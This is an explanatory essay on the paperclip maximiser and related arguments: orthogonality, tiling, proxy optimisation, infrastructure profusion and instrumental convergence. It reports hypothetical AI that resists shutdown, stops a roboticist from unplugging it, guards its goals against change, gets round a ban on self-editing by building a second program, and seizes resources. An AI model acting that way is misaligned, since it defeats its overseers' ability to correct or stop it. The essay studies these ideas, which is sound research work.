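# Would advanced AI produce a dull future? Paperclip maximisers, replicators and the range of outcomes

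## The paperclip maximiser and what it claims

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In it, a machine far more capable than any human has the sole aim of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth and then parts of outer space over to paperclip production. It kills people without malice, because it can use the matter in their bodies and because they might otherwise switch it off.

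The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the paperclip maximiser thought experiment in 2003. It is the best known of several in which advanced AI leads to a dull future, with the universe full of one worthless thing or crowded with agents that do nothing except spread. These thought experiments don't show how often real machines would produce such a future, and people have used the paperclip case to support claims of very different strength.

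### Bostrom's version and an uncertain origin

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is a six-page survey of the prospects for superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. It mentions paperclips twice, first in a list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from earlier technologies. Bostrom observes there that artificial minds need not share human motives. He writes that a superintelligence might wish only to serve humanity, but that it also seems "perfectly possible" for one to have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as it can, and to resist any attempt to change that goal.

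Bostrom returns to paperclips when he discusses what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers might make a big mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system, and the superintelligence might then turn first the Earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

The story relies on two further assumptions to get from a bad goal to the loss of the planet. Bostrom expects the first superintelligence to be very powerful and quite possibly without rivals, because it would plan better than anyone else and could develop new technologies, including weapons. An unrivalled AI would create a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, as would a world government whose laws no country could defy. Bostrom also expects the AI to keep its goal, because an agent that wants X has a reason not to become one that wants Y if it sees that the change would lead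 to less X. He limits this point to agents with a clearly identified top goal, which he notes human beings might not have.

The origin of the paperclip example is uncertain. On 11 March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mentioned hostile AIs whose intelligence went entirely into making paperclips in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July. Yudkowsky's message was public first, but academics write conference papers months ahead, and the two men knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites Yudkowsky on other matters but credits nobody for the paperclips.

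Yudkowsky believes he wrote an even earlier message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. In MIRI's transcript *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), the podcaster Sam Harris asks him about the origin. He answers "As far as I know, it's me", and adds that it could still be Bostrom. Volunteer editors on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, have also changed whom they credit. In the edit history of the forum's entry *Paperclip Maximizer*, the credit moves from Bostrom's paper to conversations between the two men. The later version, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, credits Yudkowsky's mailing-list message.

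### Two readings

Many people take the paperclip maximiser as a warning about faulty instructions. Someone tells a capable AI to make paperclips, and it does exactly that, without the limits that a human worker would take for granted. TDWI's *The Thought Experiment Behind AI Alignment* (2026), an article for data professionals, begins its retelling with an AI that is given a single goal, to maximise the number of paperclips in the world.

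Yudkowsky says he feared that researchers would try to give an AI a sensible goal and fail. They would end up with a "randomly rolled utility function" whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape resembling a paperclip. He told Harris that the story had changed as people passed it on, until it was about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe. He expects the first AI with general abilities to come from a laboratory that is trying to build one, and he thinks the researchers there will not be foolish enough to ask it for paperclips.

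A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. A very simple utility function gives one point for every paperclip in the universe. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the option it expects to score highest on some measure, and it never treats any score as enough. A shopkeeper who maximised income would keep selling for ever, whatever the harm to family and health, rather than go home early after a good morning.

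Yudkowsky's version, which one might call the training reading, fits the way engineers now build AI. They adjust the numerical settings of a neural network until its behaviour scores well on some test, such as following orders safely, rather than writing its goals in line by line. Whatever forms inside the network has to produce good behaviour during training, but it need not be the goal the engineers intended. If the system later becomes powerful enough to pursue its own goal without restraint, the most efficient way to do so may be to make some pattern of molecules that no human has any use for. People who prefer this reading often call the patterns squiggles. They imagine them as tiny because, if each one scores a point, smaller ones yield more points from the same matter.

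Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares tell a current version of this story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a fictional AI named Sable. They explain in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, on the book's website, that training for effectiveness gives Sable habits such as probing the boundaries of every problem and never wasting a scarce resource. These habits then develop into preferences that nobody intended.

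Both readings end with a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. A more everyday example would be a system that developers train to tell the truth but that ends up aiming only to please its users. Specialists call it an outer alignment failure when people give the AI the wrong goal, and an inner alignment failure when they train it towards one goal and it comes to pursue another.

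If the problem is the order, people can word their orders better, and a critic can fairly reply that nobody would order endless paperclips anyway. Neither answer helps if training does not reliably produce the goal developers chose, however well they describe it.

The early texts do not fit neatly under either heading. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom blames a mistake in the design of a goal system. Nobody in the paper asks for paperclips, though he does picture designers setting down goals explicitly. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses the example of an AI instructed to maximise paperclip production, so the popular version is not just a garbled copy of Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's message of March 2003 mentions paperclips only in passing, and the evidence for what he meant is largely his own later account.

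The choice of paperclips matters less. According to the Alignment Forum's entry, they make a good example because they carry little emotional weight and nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximiser, whereas an AI that sets out to cure cancer would stir up feelings about cancer. Yudkowsky uses paperclips to stand for anything that would be worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", meaning to an observer willing to find value in very alien things.

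### Can something so clever want something so pointless?

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. If someone takes a night job to pay for a daughter's violin lessons, the job is an instrumental goal and the daughter's happiness is probably a final one. The paperclip maximiser's final goal is paperclips, and its instrumental goals include steel, electricity and freedom from interference.

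The claim that a highly intelligent machine could have such a final goal is called the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. He argues that almost every point on the graph is a possible agent, so more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the digits of pi for ever.

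Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks the man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because such a man could still plan superbly. Similarly, the thesis could hold even if there were objective moral truths that move every fully rational being to act, because a machine might be unable to grasp those truths and still be excellent at achieving its goals.

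Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Yudkowsky puts the claim more strongly, holding that an arbitrarily powerful intelligence can pursue arbitrary achievable goals without defective reasoning or a peculiar construction. To make this plausible, he imagines a visitor from another dimension who offers humanity a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip. People would work out how to make enormous numbers of them. They would also keep growing food and doing science, since a starving or ignorant civilisation makes fewer paperclips. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical problem, and Yudkowsky sees no reason it would solve it less well.

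This is a convincing argument that skill can serve a pointless end. It does not explain how a machine would come to have that end, because the people in the story get their reason for making paperclips from the visitor. Yudkowsky also grants that intelligence and goals do not vary independently in every kind of mind. He says that making a human smarter may well change that person's values.

The economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, accepts a modest form of the thesis. Yudkowsky had challenged him to deny a list of statements. In reply, Caplan (2016) agreed with part of one statement, that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of it too full of jargon to judge.

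### Possible, typical, predicted

Single-objective cases are thought experiments in which an AI's final goal is to maximise the amount of one simple thing. One may claim that such a future is possible, that it is typical of some class of AI systems, or that it will happen. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it. A shuffled pack of cards, for example, can come out in perfect order, but this is not typical, and nobody would predict it of the next pack.

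In his two papers, Bostrom defends the claim that a paperclip maximiser is possible. In 2003 he also describes the good that a superintelligence could do, and concludes that building one as soon as possible, with great care, seems to minimise the overall risk. This advice suggests that he did not expect a paperclip outcome. In a footnote to the 2012 paper he adds that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. He also remarks that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is relevant to which goals are typical only if ease of construction decides which goals AI systems end up with.

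Many readers accept that a paperclip maximiser is possible but not that it is typical of advanced AI. *Where I'm at with AI risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a superintelligent AI could have "a simple, dumb goal" but asks why training would produce one. Killing everyone would presumably earn a system a massive penalty in training, so why would it not learn complex goals with human-like constraints?

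Yudkowsky makes all three claims, but the worthless future he predicts need not contain any paperclips. In a 2024 essay he considers what happens if training yields "wacky uncontrolled utility functions with a hundred pieces". He argues that at least one of the hundred would probably be a goal that the AI could always serve slightly better with more energy, which would be reason enough to enclose the Sun in solar collectors and leave the Earth dark. Elsewhere he has said that people talk about a superintelligence with one goal because it is easier to explain, and that one with a hundred goals would lead to the same result. The only way he sees to avoid this is an international treaty that shuts down the development of superintelligence everywhere.

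Yudkowsky is much less sure that the future would be uniform. In an online exchange, he was asked how likely an uncontrolled superintelligence would be to spend most of its resources on tiny squiggles. He guessed about one in four, but said that he had never considered the question before and might be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. He wrote that the objects could just as well be giant mechanical clocks, provided that they had no value. So an argument that AI systems will have many goals counts against tiling (filling all available space with copies of one pattern), but it does not by itself answer Yudkowsky's main prediction.

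### Variety inside a future, and variety among futures

A dull future could also arise without a maximiser. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom notes that copying a software mind would cost almost nothing once the hardware existed. Where many such minds compete, the kinds that copy themselves fastest become common, whether or not anyone wanted them. The world might then fill with replicators (things that make copies of themselves) that do little besides spread.

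The variety of the future can mean two things. Internal variety is how many different things a single future contains, and the range of outcomes is how many different futures are plausible. If every superintelligence ends up with one simple goal, and nobody can foresee which, the future might be all paperclips, all sand-counting or all digits of pi. The range of outcomes is then wide, but each future is monotonous. If every plausible path instead leads to the same lasting federation of a thousand cultures, each with its own languages and arts, the range is narrow but the future has great internal variety. Yudkowsky's phrase about a randomly rolled utility function concerns the range of outcomes, and his picture of molecular squiggles concerns internal variety.

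A single final goal does not determine how varied a world is either. In *Let's make paperclips!*, the computer scientist Venkat Arun suspects that a world committed to making paperclips would be "surprisingly rich". Yudkowsky's story of the visitor partly supports him, since the civilisation that makes paperclips for pay keeps its farms and laboratories. In a maximiser's world, though, such things would exist only as a means of making paperclips, and might last only until no matter was left to convert.

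## Why maximising can give extreme and repetitive results

Whether a maximiser produces one thing or many depends largely on the shape of its utility function, that is, on how much another unit of something adds to the score when plenty of it already exists.

### Dividing 100 units of matter

Suppose an AI has 100 units of matter to divide among music, gardens, bridges and paperclips. Its utility function weights them at 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, so it values them almost equally.

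If the function is linear, each unit of a good adds the same amount to the score, however many units there are already. Moving a unit of matter from gardens to music lowers the score by 0.99 and raises it by 1.00. This is as true of the last unit of garden as of the first, so the AI keeps moving matter until only music is left. It then scores 100, about 1.5 per cent more than the 98.5 it would get from an even split, but has none of the other three things it cares about.

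If the function is logarithmic, each extra unit adds less than the one before. The score is 1.00 × log(music) + 0.99 × log(gardens) and so on. One more unit of a good adds roughly its weight divided by the amount that already exists. The AI can improve its score by moving matter between the four goods until this ratio is the same for all of them, which leaves the amounts in proportion to the weights.

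| Good | Weight | Units if utility is linear | Units if utility is logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 1.00 | 100 | 25.4 |
| Gardens | 0.99 | 0 | 25.1 |
| Bridges | 0.98 | 0 | 24.9 |
| Paperclips | 0.97 | 0 | 24.6 |
| Sculpture | left out | 0 | 0 |

The AI is a maximiser in both columns, so it can always raise its score further. Economists call the pattern in the last column diminishing returns. The AI uses no matter for sculpture in either case, because using that matter for something else would raise the score.

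Even with diminishing returns, the AI can leave some goods on the list out entirely. If the value of each good follows a plain logarithm, it falls without limit as the amount approaches zero, so the AI will always make at least a little of everything. If it follows a curve such as log(1 + amount), the value doesn't fall without limit, and the AI may make none of a good with a low weight. With all 100 units in music, one more unit of music would still add about 0.0099. A good with a weight of 0.005 would add at most 0.005 per unit, so it would get nothing.

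The split can also change with scale. Imagine that the AI values music at 1,000 × log(amount) and paperclips at a flat 0.001 each. With 100 units of matter it makes only music, since even the last unit adds about 10 in value. With a trillion units it stops at a million units of music, because another unit would add no more value than a paperclip, and turns the remaining 99.9999 per cent into paperclips. Yudkowsky's utility function with a hundred pieces would also put nearly everything into one piece at a large enough scale if that piece were open-ended. There would still be ten thousand times more music than in the 100-unit case.

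A maximiser that is unsure which goal is right may still pursue only one. An AI might think it 51 per cent likely that only music matters and 49 per cent likely that only gardens do. If value is linear in the amount made in both cases, a unit of music is worth 0.51 on average and a unit of garden 0.49, so the AI makes only music.

The paperclip story assumes a linear goal, in which each paperclip is worth one point. Anyone who thinks that advanced AI would typically produce one thing needs a reason to expect linear goals, or at least goals with a linear part that dominates at large scale.

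### Copying the best pattern

Tiling has a different cause. Divide space into N regions with the same size and materials, and let u(p) be the score for filling one region with pattern p. Suppose that the AI's total score is the sum over regions, u(p₁) + u(p₂) + … + u(p_N), and that nothing it builds in one region affects what it can build or score in another. The AI can then choose a pattern for each region separately, and it faces the same choice every time. If some pattern p* scores highest, the best possible total is N × u(p*), and the AI gets it by building p* everywhere. Putting another pattern q in one region would lower the total by u(p*) − u(q). The AI could mix patterns without lowering its total only if they tied exactly for the highest score.

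Nothing here requires p* to be simple. It could be a city with a university and an opera house, in which case the AI would build the same city, with the same books in the library, in every region. Whether the later copies would be worth less than the first is a separate, moral question. Diminishing returns within each region would not prevent the repetition, because the AI would still give every region 25.4 units of music and 25.1 of garden, arranged identically. The regions can also be stretches of time, in which case the AI would repeat the best hour for as long as it could.

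The derivation fails if a pattern's score depends on what exists elsewhere. Suppose there are a thousand regions, and the available patterns score 10, 9, 8, 7 and so on. The designers add a bonus of 3 points for each distinct pattern in the universe. Replacing one copy of the best pattern with the second-best loses 1 point and gains 3, and replacing another with the third-best loses 2 and gains 3. Adding the fourth-best would lose as much as it gained. The AI therefore still fills almost every region with its favourite, building 998 copies of it and one each of two others.

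A stronger remedy is to apply diminishing returns to the copies themselves, so that n copies of a pattern are worth its weight × log(1 + n). With 100 regions and four patterns weighted like the four goods above, the AI builds 25 of each. If it has a long list of patterns, a second copy of the best one adds 0.41 times its weight, while the first copy of a new pattern adds 0.69 times that pattern's weight. The AI therefore builds one of every pattern with at least 59 per cent of the best one's weight before it repeats any. The designers must still decide what makes two patterns different. If any physical difference counts, the AI can fill space with paperclips that differ only in their serial numbers.

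### What happens to things the objective omits

People can rarely write down everything they care about, so they often give a machine a proxy, a simpler measure that stands in for the real goal. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general analysis of what happens to the things people care about that the proxy leaves out, such as sculpture.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, human utility depends on several attributes of the world and rises when any of them rises. Resources are limited, so past some point raising one attribute means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum. A robot maximises a proxy for human utility that includes only some of the attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly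 and use the freed resources to raise one in the proxy. The proof holds even if the proxy has diminishing returns, so diminishing returns do not protect the attributes it omits.

Their example is a recommender system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, since well-being is very hard to measure. As the system optimises the proxy, utility rises for a while and then falls. If none of the four can go below zero, the best outcome for the designers is 5 of each, a total of 20. The system settles at about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and zero for diversity and well-being, a total of about 14.1.

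An attribute can fall to its minimum without causing a disaster. To show when disaster follows, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition called compactness. Roughly, it means that if you keep changing the world in any one direction, you eventually run out of resources or reach a bad state. Under this condition, pursuing any incomplete proxy to the limit brings human utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

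The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, thinks compactness is the wrong condition. He describes a world with two features, happiness and beauty, where utility is their sum and neither can fall below zero. The resource limit is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. A machine that maximises happiness alone ends with about 4.25 happiness and no beauty. Compactness holds wherever the world starts, but utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 of each feature, and rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, if it started with 2 of each. Compactness also rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and Neth sees no reason to think proxies are harmless for people whose values have such a limit.

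He proposes a simpler test, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today and every possible world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they started. This seems a fair statement of what the argument needs, and it makes clear that the result depends on how much the omitted feature matters. The result also concerns only the long run, so the proxy could still do good for a long time first.

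The problem remains even when a proxy includes every attribute people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that increase with each of these attributes but trade them off differently than people do. In one example, an AI runs a restaurant, and its goal includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some such proxies are highest when the AI serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is zero. Cross and colleagues prove that these proxies exist, but note that they have not shown them to be likely.

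The example of the four goods suggests that getting the curve wrong does far more harm than getting a weight slightly wrong. If the logarithmic AI wrongly weighted bridges at 1.01, bridges would get 25.4 units instead of 24.9, which nobody would mind. But if people's values are logarithmic and the AI's are linear, three of the four goods vanish even if every weight is correct.

Other models drop the list of attributes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers fixed objectives that score only outcomes. It gives conditions under which a capable enough agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Incompetent agents are safe in this model; a robot with an untrained network, for example, just falls over. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount even produces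 good results. Much of the conclusion depends on the assumption that almost all outcomes are nearly worthless, so a powerful agent with the wrong target is likely to reach one of them.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the gap between proxy and goal as a random error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. When extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme successes, picking the options with the highest proxy scores becomes useless and then harmful.

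A faulty proxy can also make an agent repeat itself. In the main example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching its goal, but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy mistakenly gives a twentieth of that reward for each step the agent spends at an intermediate stage. If the reward for the goal is 100 and the agent can reach it once every thousand steps, it earns an average of 0.1 per step. Staying at the intermediate stage earns 5 per step, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays there permanently.

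Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that the AI could leave unchanged any attributes the proxy omits, or that people could revise the proxy at regular intervals. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state in their model. Neth objects that this requires measuring the things that people adopted a proxy to avoid measuring. He suggests stopping the AI when things start getting worse, which would require people to notice in time and the AI to let them switch it off.

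### Exactly one million paperclips

Giving an AI a satiable goal, one that it can fully or nearly meet with limited resources, may not stop it from using far more. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* considers an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips. As Salib and Goldstein (2025) retell it in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, the AI makes its million, cannot be completely sure that it counted correctly, and eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips. Bostrom calls this kind of outcome infrastructure profusion. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, illustrates it with an AI whose goal is only ten paperclips.

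Suppose the AI scores 1 if exactly a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is then the probability that it has succeeded, which it puts at 99.9999 per cent when it finishes making them. Another round of checks would remove nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, because the AI could correct any mistake it found, and this would add 0.0000009 to the expected score. All the later rounds together could add at most 0.0000001. A maximiser would keep checking however small the gain, as long as no other action had a higher expected score. Bostrom states this condition in a footnote about an agent whose goal is 32 paperclips.

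Capping the AI's score therefore does not limit its effort. The AI will go on for ever if it can never be certain that it has reached the maximum score, can still correct mistakes, loses nothing by continuing, and has no better use for its resources. In 2012 Bostrom argued that expansion could come to require very few resources, since one self-copying space probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. He expected less expansion from an agent that lacked such technology or whose rivals had already claimed everything within reach.

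Designers can try to remove any of these conditions:

- **A cost.** If each round of checks costs a billionth of a point, the AI in the example stops after three. The charge has to cover every way of using resources, including getting someone else to do the checking.
- **A deadline.** If only the number of paperclips at midnight counts, then after midnight the AI can no longer correct anything, and checking is pointless. It may still throw everything it has at the task until then. A yearly quota gives it a reason not to wreck next year's production, but also a reason to care about every year to come.
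- **A threshold.** An AI could accept any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success. It would then have no need to recount, but the rule doesn't distinguish between plans that pass, and one of them may involve a great many factories.
- **A random choice among good plans.** Cross and colleagues recommend designs such as the quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of possible actions. If one action in a million is disastrous, the chance of picking a disaster is at most one in ten thousand. A maximiser might choose it every time. The price is somewhat worse performance, and small risks add up over many decisions.

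The AI might also not be a maximiser at all. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, calls machines pseudo-agents if they push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. Her range runs from an ordinary thermostat to a system that builds a vast mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. She notes that perfect maximisation would take an infeasible amount of computation, so every real system falls short of it to some degree. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a language model recounting paperclips until it has consumed the world. Their doubt is about the kind of AI people build, and it does not affect the reasoning about maximisers.

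An experiment with small learning systems shows a different way for a bounded goal to go wrong. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave simulated agents three needs that grew over time and rewarded them for relieving those needs, with this reward capped at a total of 0.75 per attempt. The agents could earn a separate reward by fetching a key, opening a door and reaching a goal. Of 80 training runs, 71 produced an agent that reliably solved this task. When Metoyer added a shortcut, an action that simply reset the needs, only 2 of 80 did.

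Even with the shortcut available, an agent in the layouts Metoyer checked would have earned the most reward by resetting its needs once or twice and then finishing the task. The learning method failed to find this strategy, and the agents went on acting almost at random. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20. These are tiny systems in a grid world, so they reveal little about a superintelligence, but they do show that capping reward without a suitable penalty is not enough to keep a learner on its task.

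### Complicated means to a simple end

An AI whose utility function is linear in paperclips and includes nothing else can still build more than one industry. Suppose that it has 100 units of resources to divide between ore and power, and that the number of paperclips it can make is the square root of ore × power. It makes no paperclips if it puts everything into ore, and 50 if it divides the resources equally. This variety comes from how production works, since the utility function has no term for variety. Real manufacturing needs far more than two inputs, and most of them have diminishing returns, as when the thousandth good metallurgist helps much less than the first.

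Bostrom argues that an AI with such a goal would have reasons to seek knowledge, better technology, defences and a way to travel through space, to gather resources. Even a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build computers that worked out better uses for the planet and stronger defences around it.

A paperclip maximiser might make its paperclips very late. If its machines can double in number every year, and it can turn them into paperclips at any time, waiting thirty years gives it about a billion times as many paperclips. An AI that counts only the final total would therefore make none until the end. Before then, a visitor would see mines, shipyards and research institutes, and might have trouble guessing their purpose.

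The argument for tiling applies to factories as well as paperclips. An AI would presumably copy its best factory design wherever conditions were the same, but conditions would often differ, and a factory that works close to a star may be useless on a frozen moon. Identical defences also share the same weaknesses, so a risk of attack would give the AI a reason to vary them.

Some of this variety might disappear long before the matter ran out. Bostrom mentions the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain. A paperclip maximiser that had learned everything relevant to paperclips could similarly break down its laboratories for material. It would need its mines and ships for longer. Bostrom expects expansion to continue until the accelerating growth of the universe puts the remaining matter out of reach.

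## Instrumental convergence: different goals, similar means

Like a paperclip maximiser, a machine that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi would need mines, power stations and defences, and would have reason to stop people from switching it off. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same instrumental goals. If so, people could predict part of what a superintelligence would do without knowing what it wanted. But similar means may not lead to similar futures.

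### A chess robot and five shared means

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, he predicts that such a robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds a roboticist who keeps trying to unplug the robot. The robot then has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently, and because its utility function counts only chess, nothing in it rules out murder. By 2016 Omohundro was tired of audiences who disputed the point. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, he argued that a robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play should try to stay on, and he wrote that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding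 this.

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, and expects them in advanced AI of any design unless designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom avoids the word because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most people have good reason to file their tax returns, whatever else they want, but they don't have a drive to do so. Bostrom's thesis is that some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

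Talk of increasing the chances of achieving a goal suits goals that an agent either reaches or misses. A paperclip maximiser has no target number to reach, so we have to talk instead about raising the expected number of paperclips. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal.

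Bostrom names five shared means, and allows exceptions to all of them.

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal | Software with many identical copies may not care which of them survives |
| Keeping one's final goals | A future self with other goals would work for something else | An agent may adopt the goal of keeping its promises, so that others will trust it |
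| Self-improvement | Better reasoning improves every later decision | An agent with reliable expert advice may not need it |
| Better technology | It yields more of what the agent wants from the same materials | A world government may avoid inventions that would help rebels |
| Resources | Matter, energy, space and time can serve almost any goal | Getting them may cost more than they are worth |

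An agent has a reason to improve itself because the benefits last. If designers forbid an AI to edit its own code, Omohundro expects it to treat the ban as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second program to do the forbidden work. But a careless edit could change the AI's goals, so it has a reason to study itself first. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to burn them, that would be a disaster by its current standards, so it should guard its goals against tampering. He allows that an agent might sometimes change its own goals, for example by deleting part of its utility function to save storage space, or by adding a taste for revenge and advertising it as a deterrent.

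*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) rejects the argument that rational agents have reason to keep their goals. It argues that rationality requires an agent to take the means to the goals it has, so an agent that abandons a goal does not break this rule, because it no longer has the goal. A commenter on the website LessWrong replied that engineers may well build AIs that use their present values to judge all future states, as humans roughly do. This reply seems right for a maximiser, which scores every future on the same measure, including futures in which its goals have changed.

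### One outcome or three

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A leads to a world of music. Option B leads to a second choice, between a world of gardens, one of bridges and one of paperclips. Nobody knows which of the four worlds the agent likes best, and each is equally likely. It will choose A if it likes music best and B otherwise, so there is a three in four chance that it chooses B.

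Of a thousand such agents, about 750 choose B, and an observer who knew nothing about their goals could have predicted that. At the second choice they separate, and about 250 go to each of the three worlds. The other 250 are already in the world of music. The final worlds are exactly as varied as the agents' favourites, even though most of the agents made the same first move. If B led to 99 worlds instead of three, 99 per cent of agents would choose it, and each of the hundred worlds would get 1 per cent of them.

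The preference for B disappears if B is risky enough. Suppose each agent assigns each world a random value between 0 and 1, and choosing B carries a one-in-three risk of getting something worth 0. Exactly half of the agents then choose B.

In the 2021 paper *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues prove general versions of the three-in-four result. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. It tries to make the sum of its rewards as large as possible, giving later rewards less weight. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad sets out their definition of the power an agent has in a state s:

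Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest total reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is how well we could expect an agent to do from its present position if we did not yet know its goal.

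Turner and colleagues take any set of rewards and count the ways to assign them to the states, so they do not need to say how likely each goal is. The values 4, 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to the four worlds in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the best world behind option B. The counts are the same for any four different numbers.

Turner and colleagues' first theorem compares two states, where the futures open from the first include a relabelled copy of those open from the second. The first state then gives the agent more power under at least as many shufflings as the second does. The second theorem gives the same result for which move is best, provided the agent can reach the two sets of futures only through the two moves being compared. An agent that has shut down stays in one state for ever, as if it had chosen option A, so most shufflings favour staying on. Turner and colleagues also conjecture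 that agents who care enough about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad points out that they give no extended argument for this.

The theorems assume an agent that finds the best possible plan and cares only about the total reward from the states it visits. They also give equal weight to every way of shuffling rewards among states, but training might make some goals far more likely than others.

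Another problem is that the count depends on how one divides the outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep in many different ways but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems favour entering it. Similarly, if option A led to nine worlds of music, each in a different key, nine agents in twelve would choose A. One can fairly object that no sensible agent would care about the key, but that relies on knowing something about what agents care about, and the counting was supposed to work without that knowledge.

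### How strong is the bias?

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts much of what Bostrom's argument requires. He imagines a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. Before the sampling, every possible world has the same expected value for her. Her actual value for a world is as likely to be a given distance above that level as the same distance below it, and knowing how much she values some worlds reveals nothing about how much she values the rest.

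Gallow proves that if Sia makes only one choice, between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. If option B led to a lottery between gardens, bridges and paperclips, only half of the agents would choose it. B's advantage in the original example comes entirely from the second choice.

He does find three biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result may be very good or very bad by Sia's standards. A lottery's value is an average over several possible results, so it tends to fall in the middle, which makes the lottery less likely to be the best of three or more acts. The effect can be small. In one illustration, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

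Sia is also biased towards acts that give her more choices later. Suppose she sees a new prize every day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait. On the first day she will very probably wait, because any of the later prizes might be the one she likes best.

The third bias supports Bostrom directly, since it favours Sia keeping her current desires. Suppose she can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change her desires in a way that will make her take the first prize. If each of the three possible results is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two times in three, because two of the results involve keeping them.

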